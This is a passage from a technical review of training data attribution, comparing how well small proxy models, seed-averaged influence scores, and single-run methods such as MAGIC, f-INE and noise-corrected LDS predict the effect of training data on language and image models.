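A small model's loss can predict how data will affect a large model on a task, even when the small model cannot do the task itself. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, some small proxy models answered no more accurately than random guessing, but their losses still correlated strongly with those of the large model. Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right answer first. If better data raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 20 per cent while a wrong answer stays at 40 per cent, the loss falls but accuracy does not change, because the model still picks the wrong answer. The same improvement may produce more correct answers in the large model, which starts from a higher probability.

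Small and large models can agree on a test set's average without agreeing on each question in it. When Khaddaj and colleagues repeated the comparison for individual questions, the small and large models agreed closely on the great majority of HellaSwag items but much less consistently on SQuAD. How well a small model can stand in for a large one when an analyst wants to explain a particular answer therefore depends on the kind of question.

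They also tested smaller changes to the training data, using image networks. For each of four CIFAR-10 test images, they removed up to a tenth of the 50,000 training images, or in some cases a quarter to three quarters of the images in the test image's class. They removed some images at random and others because an attribution method or a similarity measure ranked them at the top or bottom. They averaged eight networks for each version of the data and found that a small network's confidence in the right class varied linearly with that of a network with 64 times as many weights. Although they used only four test images, the result shows that small and large models can agree even when only part of the dataset changes.

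### Attribution scores from small image networks

The comparison of losses does not use influence scores. Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether the scores also carry over between model sizes. They computed TRAK scores on image networks of many widths, averaging over eight networks per width, and used the LDS to measure how well each set of scores predicted the widest network's response to retraining.

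On ImageNet, scores from the narrowest network were almost as useful for predicting the widest network as the widest network's own scores, with an LDS of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the narrowest network as 1,000 times smaller, but the sizes they list, 242,000 and 181 million weights, differ by a factor of about 750. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

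They were almost as useful, but neither set was very useful. The square of 0.21 is about 0.04, so the scores account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in the retrained networks' rankings. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to the limits of current attribution methods, and acknowledge that better methods might show a different relationship between proxy size and accuracy. A more accurate method could, for instance, detect effects specific to the large network, which no small proxy would share. The experiment cannot rule this out because the scores capture so little.

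Khaddaj and colleagues also show the training images with the highest and lowest scores for a few test images. For a photograph of a great white shark, the most helpful images were other great white sharks and the most harmful were tiger sharks in networks of three widths, and many of the images were the same across widths. The networks' complete rankings agree much less than these examples do.

### Where the losses agree and the document scores do not

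The study's most relevant comparison for the dispute over stability is in its appendix. Khaddaj and colleagues used language models of three sizes to estimate how much each of 80 million passages of training text influenced a model's overall performance on LAMBADA and on SQuAD. They averaged TRAK scores over three models of each size, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores for different sizes.

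| Models compared | LAMBADA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million and 350 million parameters | 0.22 | 0.087 |
| 350 million and 760 million | 0.28 | 0.089 |
| 125 million and 760 million | 0.16 | 0.054 |

For LAMBADA, the 57-million-parameter model's losses accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the large model's losses across training sets. But the passage scores of a model twice that size had a correlation of only 0.16 with the large model's. So the study that argues most strongly for agreement across scale also found disagreement on single passages, almost as severe as that between the models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, whose correlation was near zero.

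The first result compares the measured losses of trained models when the whole dataset changes, while the second compares estimates of what each passage contributed. Part of the disagreement in the second may come from the estimates themselves. Khaddaj and colleagues do not report how reliable the scores are, so readers cannot tell from their figures how much of the disagreement comes from model size.

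Even without estimation error, high agreement on datasets is compatible with low agreement on passages. Suppose a passage's score is the sum of two parts. One depends on the passage's source, such as Wikipedia or arXiv, and is the same in both models. The other is specific to the passage and the model, and is independent between the models. If the shared part makes up 5 per cent of the variance, the passage scores of the two models have a correlation of 0.05. Now take the average score of 1,000 passages from each source. The variance of the independent part shrinks by a factor of 1,000, from 0.95 to 0.00095, while the variance of the shared part remains 0.05. The correlation between the two models' averages is

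0.05 / (0.05 + 0.00095) ≈ 0.98

Averaging helps here because each group contains a single source. Random subsets of all the passages would contain nearly the same mixture of sources, so their totals would differ mainly in their independent parts, and the correlation would stay at 0.05. The ten training sets in the main experiment differ by source or by deliberate selection, which makes agreement more likely. The calculation shows only that the two findings can both be true. Measurements are needed to determine whether large models share such a source-level part.

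Influence scores agree better across image networks, and more so as the networks get wider. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between scores was 0.26 for the two narrowest networks and 0.70 for the two widest, although each pair differed by a factor of four in number of weights. A difference in size therefore cannot fully explain disagreement. The correlation between the narrowest and widest networks was 0.14.

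On CIFAR-10, influence scores from a network about 1,000 times smaller than the widest one correlated at 0.33 with the widest network's. Proxies of that size still predicted the effects of retraining nearly as well as the widest network's own scores did.

### Choosing data with a small model

Proxy scores can be used to choose training data, which does not depend on agreement about each passage. Khaddaj and colleagues did this with DsDm, a method that averages each passage's score over a sample of questions from a test, ranks all the passages and keeps the best. They kept a little under a tenth of the 80 million passages, enough to train a model with 760 million parameters. They tested this model on questions they had held back and compared it with models trained on random selections of the same size.

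The selected data gave much better results than random data on both LAMBADA and SQuAD for every size of proxy, even the smallest, which had 125 million parameters and took 34 times less computation to train than the large model. As the proxies got smaller, the benefit began to shrink only when training the proxy took about a quarter of the large model's computation. By the paper's estimate, the whole procedure takes about six times less computation with the smallest proxy than with the large model. This saving is smaller than the saving in training because nearly all the computation goes into scoring 80 million passages.

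The result is surprising given the SQuAD correlation of 0.054. If two sets of scores are jointly normal with that correlation, the top 9 per cent of each ranking share only about 11 per cent of their passages, barely more than the 9 per cent expected by chance. Real scores may agree more at the top than this assumption implies. Still, two selections made up mostly of different passages can probably both improve SQuAD performance.

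A successful selection therefore shows that a small model can identify millions of passages that together help a large one, but it doesn't show whether any one of them, such as a particular writer's book, helps.

### How often does a small run pick the better dataset?

Developers usually compare whole datasets instead of computing influence scores. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often such comparisons lead to the right choice. They trained 1,050 language models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Many of the datasets are similar, such as the same collection with and without text from Reddit, or one web collection filtered at several levels of strictness. This makes the test harder than comparing sources as different as Wikipedia and Markdown.

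For each of the 300 pairs that the 25 datasets form, Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models' results predicted which dataset gave the better model at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. They averaged the large models' results over three seeds, so that one lucky run was less likely to decide the winner. Ranking the datasets by the results of 150-million-parameter models picked the better dataset in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.6, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

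The success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent on the small models, but it depended heavily on the test. For ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, models that used 100,000 times less computation than the target were consistently useful for prediction. Predictions for HellaSwag required far more computation, and those for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, beat a trivial guess only when they came from partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves. Another method fitted a curve to the results of several small sizes and extended it to the large size, but none of its eight versions did better than ranking the datasets at one size.

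Magnusson and colleagues explain these differences by comparing the spread, which is how far apart the datasets' scores lie on a test, with the noise, which is how much the score for one dataset varies between seeds. Small runs can identify the best dataset when the spread is large relative to the noise. For models with 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some datasets, enough to hide a modest difference in quality. Both quantities also depend on how performance is measured. Using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made several tests, including HellaSwag and two programming tests, more than 80 per cent predictable with 0.01 per cent of the target's computation. At small scale, accuracy on the programming tests had been almost useless for prediction. Two mathematics tests stayed close to unpredictable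 with either measure.

Their second explanation concerns the shape of the learning curves. A ranking at one small size must fail whenever one dataset overtakes another as models grow, so a success rate of 80 per cent implies that this is fairly rare. But Magnusson and colleagues also report that the curves they observed crossed often, and that they could not easily tell real crossings from noise. The wrong decisions may reflect real differences between small and large models in some cases and too few seeds in others.

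### Learning rates that reverse the ranking

*DataDecide* trained all models of a given size with the same settings, whatever the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that the best dataset is the one that gives the best model after the settings are tuned to it, because developers tune large runs to suit the data they have chosen. A ranking under fixed settings may instead reflect which dataset happened to suit those settings.

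They illustrate this with two versions of a web collection called DCLM, one of which had more of its repeated text removed. They trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on each version, using two similar learning rates that a developer might choose. The original version gave the better model at the lower rate, but the version with more repeated text removed did so at the slightly higher rate. The architecture, size and data were the same in both comparisons, so scale did not cause the reversal.

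Wang and colleagues then compared 23 datasets, training small models from three families and tuning the larger target models separately for each dataset. With a standard learning rate, the Spearman correlation between the small models' ranking of the datasets and the tuned targets' ranking was below 0.75. When they cut the small models' learning rate to below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families. A developer who used small models at the standard rate to pick the few best datasets for full-scale training could end up with a validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would have given. Wang and colleagues recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual for the small models. Other settings, such as the batch size, affected the rankings much less.

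Their explanation starts from a single training step. Let η be the learning rate, ∇L the gradient of the training loss, ∇V the gradient of the validation loss, and H the Hessian of the validation loss. A step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η ∇V · ∇L + (η²/2) ∇Lᵀ H ∇L

The first term contains the gradient dot product, calculated for a whole dataset instead of a single example. The second term measures the increase in loss caused by upward curvature along a large step. It grows with the square of the learning rate, so it is negligible for tiny steps but can dominate for larger ones.

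Changing the learning rate can reverse the order of two datasets. Suppose dataset A has a gradient dot product of 3 and a curvature factor of 40, while for dataset B these values are 2 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.028 on A and by 0.0195 on B, so A looks better. With a rate of 0.1, it falls by 0.10 on A and by 0.15 on B, so B looks better.

According to Wang and colleagues, the first term depends mainly on how similar the training data is to the validation data. Its exact value differs between models, but the order of datasets by this term tends to be the same for small and large ones. This is a reason to expect agreement across scale, except at standard learning rates, where curvature disturbs the order. Agreement on datasets need not extend to individual documents, because a dataset's gradient is the average of its documents' gradients, and these averages can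 agree between models when the individual gradients do not.

Khaddaj and colleagues cite theoretical work that could explain the similarity, but they do not test a mechanism themselves. This work shows that if the initial weights and learning rates are scaled appropriately with width, a network's output approaches a fixed limit as the network grows wider. Two wide networks should then respond to data in similar ways because both are close to the same limit. The rising correlations between wider CIFAR-10 networks fit this explanation. But Khaddaj and colleagues scaled their image networks in this way, which may make those networks agree better than networks scaled in other ways.

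Wang and colleagues also use an infinite-width limit, and they prove their result for random-feature models, in which the features are random and fixed and training adjusts only the output weights. If such a model is wide enough and the learning rate is small enough, two datasets will, with high probability, rank in the same order as they would for an infinitely wide model. But training only the output weights is a convex problem under the usual squared loss, so the theorem does not address K and Søgaard's objection, which concerns networks with many solutions. The evidence for full networks is experimental and comes from target models with at most 1 billion parameters that were trained on each text once.

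## The case for defining influence over many runs, or exactly for one run

Influence scores may look unstable because researchers have not said exactly what the scores should measure. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an example's influence depends on what stays fixed when one imagines removing it. One can reshuffle the remaining data and train again, which gives the effect on a new model, or hold the original run fixed, which gives the effect on the existing model. They say researchers commonly confuse these two effects. On this view, scores from two seeds can differ without either being wrong, and researchers should define influence before they judge a method.

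In the model with two weights, a and b, removing the example 6 raised the error on the query by 0.75 in the run that started at a = 0 and lowered it by 0.25 in the run that started at a = 2. These are the single-run influences. If runs start from each point equally often, the expected influence is an increase of 0.25, which matches neither run. A researcher who computes an exact score on one run and checks it against the other will conclude that the score is unstable.

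### Influence on a distribution of outcomes

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats training as a random draw. A dataset and a training procedure determine a distribution over trained models, and each seed produces one model from it. Removing an example z changes the distribution. For an output such as the loss on a query, the distributional influence of z is

DistInf(z) = Δ(outputs after training on D, outputs after training on D without z)

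where D is the dataset and Δ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. If Δ is the difference between the means, the formula gives expected influence. It can also be the change in variance, which shows whether z makes runs more or less alike. A third option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs in one distribution would have to move to match the other, and so detects changes in shape as well as in the mean.

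An example can change the spread of outcomes without changing the mean. Suppose the two-weight model has a fourth training example, for which its prediction is the weight a alone and the correct answer is 2. Every run then ends at a = 2, b = 1, the only pair that minimises the loss. Without this example, runs end at a = 1.5 or a = 2.5, depending on where they start. The mean of a is 2 in both cases, so the example's expected influence on a is zero. But removing the example raises the variance of a from 0 to 0.25, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of a is 0.5.

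The same thing happened with a small network trained to fit a curve to a few dozen points. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Removing a different point shifted the average most. Developers could use such scores to find examples that make training less repeatable. Finding them would not improve a method's score on the usual LDS, which tests only expected influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes versions of the LDS for other measures of difference.

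### How the influence function emerges from a long run

Measuring these quantities by retraining takes many runs for every example. Unrolled differentiation avoids this by tracking how a small change in one example's weight in the loss would affect every later step of a run. Let r be the rate at which the model's weights move as z's share of the loss shrinks. On average over the random batches, a training step with learning rate η changes r by

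η(∇L(z) − H r)

The first term is the direct effect of giving z less weight in that step. The second is the effect of the whole dataset's loss, whose curvature pulls the weights back once they have moved away from their original path. Adding r/n to the trained weights estimates where the same run would have ended without z. Repeating this for several seeds estimates the distribution of models trained without z.

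If training runs long enough, the two terms balance and r stops changing. At that point H r = ∇L(z), so r = H⁻¹∇L(z), which is the influence function's estimate. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, r settles at −3 for the example 6, and the predicted shift is one third of that, or −1.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves the result for losses with many minima, whereas the usual derivation of the influence function assumes only one. The proof requires that the learning rate decay suitably, that the run settle quickly enough at a minimum, and that the gradient of z not point along a direction in which the loss is flat. Nothing pulls the weights back in flat directions, so the part of r in those directions depends on the history of the run, and the influence function omits it. In a test on the concrete data, the omitted part had almost no effect on the network's outputs. Late in training,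 the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions had a correlation of about 0.9.

The theorem explains why influence functions can be useful and still give different scores for different seeds. Each run's scores describe a shift from the minimum that run reached, and the shifts from many runs together describe the change in the distribution. But the theorem concerns the end of a long run, and developers often stop training large models well before they reach a minimum.

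A first-order estimate can also miss the effects that the distributional definition adds. In the two-weight model, the fourth example has a gradient of zero once a = 2, so the influence function predicts that removing it changes nothing in any run. On MNIST, however, influence functions predicted that removing certain training images would reduce the variance of a network's output while barely changing its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

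### How many runs a single example needs

When models were trained repeatedly on the concrete data, the effects of removing one example became visible only after averaging over a very large number of runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* concludes that leave-one-out retraining is sound in principle but noisy, because removing one example barely changes the distribution of training outcomes and a single run provides little information about that distribution.

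A rough calculation shows how many runs such a test needs. Suppose the query loss has standard deviation σ across seeds, and removing the example changes its mean by d. If N independent runs include the example and N others omit it, the difference between the two averages has standard error σ√(2/N). For d to be twice the standard error, N must be 8(σ/d)². An effect of σ/10 therefore requires 800 runs with the example and 800 without it, and an effect of σ/100 requires 80,000 of each. Giving each pair of runs the same seed, as in the *LoRIF* experiment, reduces these numbers if the paired runs stay similar.

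### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues also start from the distribution of runs but doubt that its mean is the right summary. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise has no effect. The two examples have the same expected influence, but a developer who will train only once should remove the first, because the benefit is certain, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

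They therefore define influence by how easily one could tell from a model's behaviour whether its training had included the example. The null hypothesis is that it had. A test can reject this hypothesis when the example was included, with probability α, or fail to reject it when the example was left out, with probability β. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. The curve of the lowest possible β for each α describes how distinguishable the distributions of model behaviour with and without the example are. The curves of two examples can cross, in which case neither example is more influential at every α.

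To get a single ranking, Panda and colleagues use a result from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record in its data. Training consists of many small steps. If the steps are nearly identical, the curve for the whole run approaches the curve for two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, for much the same reason that sums of many random numbers become bell-shaped. A single number, the distance μ between the two centres in standard deviations, then determines the curve:

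μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. An example with μ = 0 has no detectable effect. If μ = 1, a test that raises false alarms 5 per cent of the time misses the removal 74 per cent of the time. If μ = 3, it misses only 9 per cent. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs, so Panda and colleagues designed f-INE, an algorithm that estimates it from one. At checkpoints during training, f-INE computes the query's average gradient dot product with a random batch plus the example, and with a batch that lacks the example. It subtracts a second, separately initialised model's signal to reduce correlation between successive checkpoints. It then tests every threshold for separating the two sets of numbers, converts each threshold's error rates into a value of μ, and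 keeps the value with the largest magnitude.

f-INE's definition of influence concerns variation between runs, but its algorithm mostly measures variation between the checkpoints of one run and relies on the theory to connect the two. The theory assumes nearly identical steps, although gradients early in training can differ greatly from those at the end. Keeping the largest value of μ also favours examples with a few extreme gradient products.

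Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on MNIST with a fifth of the images mislabelled. The method found the mislabelled images about as well as TracIn and better than influence functions or TRAK, and it selected more consistent sets of images when the researchers reshuffled the data. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on a set of instructions that included 50 planted examples with responses biased against Joe Biden and 50 with responses biased against abortion. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the planted Biden examples, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. One planted story was so subtly biased that LESS scored it only 0.04, while f-INE scored it 2.64 because a few checkpoints showed an unusually strong signal.

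f-INE's scores also varied less across three seeds. The ratio of a score's standard deviation to its mean, averaged over all the training examples, was 64 per cent lower than for LESS. But this ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, and selecting the largest μ tends to move scores away from zero, so part of the improvement may come from the scale of the scores. The detection of planted instructions is better evidence, although the planted examples were chosen to have a strong and similar effect.

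### Fixing the seed

Averaging over seeds gives up on explaining any particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show what this costs by splitting the error of a prediction. Let w be a list of weights, one for each training example, with 0 for an example left out and 1 for one included. Let f(w) be the query loss after training with those weights and f̂(w) the loss that an attribution method predicts. On average over seeds,

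E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)]

A better method can reduce the first part, which Ilyas and Engstrom call the reducible error. The second, the irreducible error, is the variance between seeds, and no prediction based on the data alone can remove it. When the two-weight model trains without the example 6, it ends at a = 0.75 or a = 1.75. The best prediction for a new run is 1.25, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the irreducible error is 0.5² = 0.25.

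Ilyas and Engstrom believe the irreducible error cannot be attributed to the data. That is true of the outcome of any single draw, but the data can affect the size of the error. In the two-weight model, the fourth example reduces the variance of *a* from 0.25 to zero.

Fixing the model's initial weights, the data order and every other random choice makes f(w) a definite number for each w, so the irreducible error disappears. An attribution method can then be designed to give an exact answer about one run. MAGIC calculates how a small change in each example's weight would affect the query loss, taking every training step into account, and assumes that the effect stays linear as the weight falls to 0.

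The calculation starts with the gradient of the query loss with respect to the final model and works backwards through training. At each step, it reloads the model's state and the batch, computes how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query loss through that step, and passes the gradient back to the previous state. Each example's score is the sum of its contributions across all steps.

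This corrects a fault in TracIn, which gave two identical examples scores of 6 and 1.5 depending on their order. Increasing the first example's weight moves θ closer to 4 in the first step but leaves less distance for the second step to cover, which cancels half the gain. MAGIC accounts for this and predicts that removing either example raises the query loss by 1, while the true increase is 1.5. For removing both, it predicts an increase of 2, while the true increase is 7.5. The linear estimate is poor here because each example is half the data, but it improves when the removed examples are a smaller share of the data.

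Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples and retraining with the same seed. With 1 per cent removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing method. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. It predicted both the size of the changes in loss and their ranking. Its predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to a fifth of the training set. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, since TRAK averages over models and is not designed to predict one run.

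MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the data weights must not abruptly change how the final model responds to them. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training were enough to fix this, but the scores then exclude the data used in those steps. Their language model experiments covered only fine-tuning.

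### Long runs and rough landscapes

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters. The models were trained from scratch and learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. The 200 test problems all required adding and then multiplying, and training included no problems of this kind.

When Lee and colleagues ran MAGIC through all 30,518 steps of the smaller model's training, the gradient that it passes backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Compounded over the whole run, growth at this rate exceeds a factor of 10⁵⁰, more than ordinary 32-bit numbers can hold, and 45 per cent of the scores were not finite. Capping the gradient removed the overflow but did not make the scores accurate. Attributing only a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint worked much better:

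| Model | Steps attributed | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 30,518 (whole run, gradient capped) | 0.17–0.22 |
| 86 million | 400 | −0.08 |
| 86 million | 200 | 0.28 |
| 86 million | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 86 million | 25 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 152 million | 100 | 0.86–0.99 |

The figures for the whole run come from only 12 random removals for each of two seeds, too few to distinguish a moderate correlation from none, but enough to make accuracy like that on CIFAR-10 very unlikely. The rows also differ in batch size as well as number of steps. The 25-step tests and those on the larger model used batches twice as large as the other short tests, and smaller batches gave worse results. Still, a gradient dot product at one checkpoint had an LDS of at most 0.21 on the same removals, so following the training steps clearly helps over short stretches of training.

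Accurate scores did not agree better across runs. Rankings of individual text blocks correlated at 0.00 to 0.08 across seeds. Changing only the batch size, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) or a numerical damping term gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Most of these scores predicted the results of retraining well in their own run, so inaccurate estimation is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Patterns in the kinds of text that mattered were more repeatable.

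In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) help explain why accuracy declines over a long run. They compared the scores of an unrolling method called SGD-influence with the effect of leaving an example out of a single step while keeping the rest of the run the same. They divided the error into a mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure, the approximations in the method, and hardware effects such as rounding, which they found to be small.

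The most important mismatch concerned the optimiser. Earlier formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared its Spearman correlation with the true effects against that of the older formula:

| Model | Learning rate | Older formula | AdamW formula |
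|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

MAGIC avoids this mismatch because it differentiates the updates the optimiser made. It still shares the other error, which comes from approximating a curved response with a straight line. Deng and colleagues found that this error grows with the learning rate, which sets the error of each step, and with the number of steps left in training, over which the errors accumulate. The examples a model sees early in a long run are therefore the hardest to attribute. Deng and colleagues also developed an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. It had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the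 true error, so an analyst could use it to identify the less reliable scores.

### The cost of explaining many outputs

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on a single processor, much less time than TRAK took. A thousand queries would take a thousand times as long, while TRAK's running time would hardly change.

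Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass from a weighted sum of query losses gives the same weighted sum of their influence scores. From a limited number of these sums, they estimate each query's scores as the closest match that the sums can be combined to form. Their MAGE method chooses the weighted sums that recover the whole table of scores as accurately as possible. Their SPELL method gives every query equal importance, because otherwise a few queries with very large scores would determine the choice.

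For 500 queries and 1 per cent of the data removed, Chen and colleagues obtained these LDS values:

| Method | Backward passes | Image network, CIFAR-10 | Language model, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the computation, SPELL keeps a little over a third of MAGIC's accuracy. The attribution covered only the fine-tuning of a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages, so MAGIC's near-perfect result does not contradict the failure over a full run.

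### A recipe or a model

Expected influence suits decisions about models that do not exist yet. A developer deciding whether to license a collection of books for the next training run does not know how that run will turn out and can only compare averages. Single-run influence suits questions about an existing model, such as why it produced a defamatory sentence or whether a particular book contributed to its answer. Ilyas and Engstrom note that single-run influence is the more demanding of the two. Perfect single-run scores from many seeds would average to perfect expected scores, but no one can work out what happened in a particular run from the averages.

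Choosing a definition makes the disagreement between seeds easier to interpret but does not remove it. Suppose an example's score in one run is the sum of its expected influence and a deviation specific to that run. If the deviations are independent between runs, the correlation between two runs, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from expected influence. The correlation between two separate averages of k runs is then

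kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, in the middle of the range that Lee and colleagues found across seeds, averages of 20 runs would correlate at 0.51 and averages of 100 runs at 0.84. These figures may be too high. K and Søgaard's leave-one-out correlation of 0.24 on the digits rose only to 0.60 when they averaged over 20 networks, while the same formula gives 0.86. For a large language model, even 20 training runs are usually infeasible.

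An average over seeds also depends on the training recipe, which includes the architecture, optimiser, batch size and learning rate as well as the data, so it may not hold for another recipe. Even the effect of a whole dataset can depend on the recipe. For example, the order of the two versions of DCLM reversed at slightly different learning rates.

Exact single-run scores do not depend on a typical run, but they require that run's initial weights, data order, optimiser settings and enough saved checkpoints to reconstruct each step. A developer can keep these records, but few outsiders see them, and the scores cannot be computed from the final weights alone.

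## Is the disagreement estimation error or a real difference between models?

A document can get different influence scores in two training runs because it affected the two models differently, or because the scoring method was wrong about at least one of them. Better methods and more computation can reduce error. But if the document's effects really differed, even perfect scores for an open model would reveal little about its effect on a closed one. Researchers usually report only how well two sets of scores agree, and low agreement could have either cause.

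### The three parts of a score

The score of example z in run r can be written as a sum:

s(z, r) = m(z) + d(z, r) + e(z, r)

Here m is the shared effect, or expected influence. The run-specific effect d is z's actual effect in run r minus m. The estimation error e is the score minus the actual effect. If the three parts are independent, and d and e are also independent between runs, the correlation between two runs' scores is the share of the scores' variance that comes from m.

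Suppose the shared effect has a variance of 1 across examples, while d and e together have a variance of 9. Scores from two runs then correlate at 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging over 9 runs divides the second variance by 9, so two separate averages correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. With 81 runs in each average, the correlation is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.90.

These figures are the same however the 9 divides between d and e. It could all be estimation error, in which case every run responds to the data in the same way and the method is poor, or it could all be run-specific, in which case the method is perfect and the runs differ. K and Søgaard found that averages over 20 networks agree better than single networks, but this does not show that the single scores were wrong, because averaging helps equally in both cases.

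The usual linear datamodeling score (LDS) cannot distinguish estimation error from a real difference between models either, because it compares influence scores with retrained outputs averaged over seeds. If the shared effect accounts for a tenth of the variance in a single run's scores, those scores correlate with it at 1/√10, or about 0.32, whether the rest of the variance is error or a real difference.

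Some errors are the same in every run, and these increase agreement between runs. Suppose a method favours certain texts regardless of their effect, which adds a bias with a variance of 10 to the scores. The correlation between two runs then rises from 0.10 to (1 + 10)/(1 + 10 + 9) = 0.55, while the scores' correlation with the shared effect falls from 0.32 to 0.22.

Sindlinger and colleagues found a bias that could work this way. When they looked for the sentences behind a Wikipedia-trained model's factual answers, 22 per cent of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name followed by a date. They attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text. They used only one seed, but the scaling would probably favour short texts in any run.

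### Correcting for unreliable scores

Unreliable scores make two kinds of model look less alike than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this problem in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The corrected correlation estimates how strongly the scores would correlate if they were averaged over unlimited runs of each kind of model. For example, the observed correlation between the models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters is 0.02. If each model's scores have a reliability of 0.1, the corrected correlation is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so the two kinds of model differ a great deal. If each reliability is only 0.02, the corrected correlation is 1.0, and the difference in size has no effect. The observed correlation alone is not enough to tell which case holds.

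The correction needs precise estimates of reliability. If the reliability measured as 0.02 should have been 0.03, the corrected correlation falls from 1.0 to 0.67. If it should have been 0.01, the formula gives 2.0, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also doesn't remove shared bias, so two models scored with the same flawed method may appear to agree perfectly.

The interpretation of Khaddaj and colleagues' passage scores depends heavily on the missing reliabilities. On LAMBADA, the scores from models with 125 million and 760 million parameters had a correlation of 0.16 after averaging over three models of each size. Unreliability alone could explain this correlation if the averages had a reliability of 0.16, which corresponds to about 0.06 for single models. In *MathaMAGICal*, the correlations across seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. That paper used a different method and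 different models, so its results do not show that size made no difference in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment, but they make that a serious possibility.

### Noise in the retrained models

Retraining also gives noisy results, which can make accurate scores look wrong. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, developed a way to remove this noise from the LDS. Let F be a model's output after training on a given subset of the data, averaged over all possible seeds. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance of F between subsets. If researchers train R models on each subset and average their outputs, then

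observed correlation = correlation with F / √(1 + λ/R)

The noise therefore lowers the LDS however many subsets the researchers use. To correct for it, Vary and colleagues train at least two models on every subset. Models trained on the same subset differ only because of the seed, so the variance between them measures the noise. They subtract the noise that remains in the averages and use the remaining variance, which is caused by the data, to recompute the correlation. They then convert the result from a Pearson to a Spearman correlation, assuming that predictions and outputs are roughly jointly normal.

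The correction reduces the number of retrainings needed for evaluation. Under the theoretical bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many retrainings with ordinary averaging, but four times as many with the correction. In experiments with an image network and two language models, the correction reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings. When the bias that comes from using few subsets was also removed, 32 subsets gave the accuracy on the image network that otherwise took 96.

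The noise measurements are relevant to whether runs really differ. Each subset contained a random half of the data. The ratios in the table are medians over queries, and the last two columns are derived from them.

| Experiment | Noise-to-signal ratio λ | Correlation between outputs from two seeds | Share of the correlation that remains with one model per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.23 | 48% |
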